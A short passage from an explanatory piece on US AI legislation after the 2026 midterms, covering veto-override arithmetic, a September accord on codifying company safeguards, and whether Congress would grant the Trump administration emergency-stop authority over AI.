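Trump is the larger obstacle. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that he keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On those early counts, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign a bill, and the September accord said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. But those steps concern companies' own safeguards, and Trump insisted throughout September that he already had the power he needed.

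A Democratic majority would also have to decide whether to give President Trump's administration emergency-stop authority. His term runs until January 2029, so if Congress passed a law in 2027, his appointees would be the first to use it.
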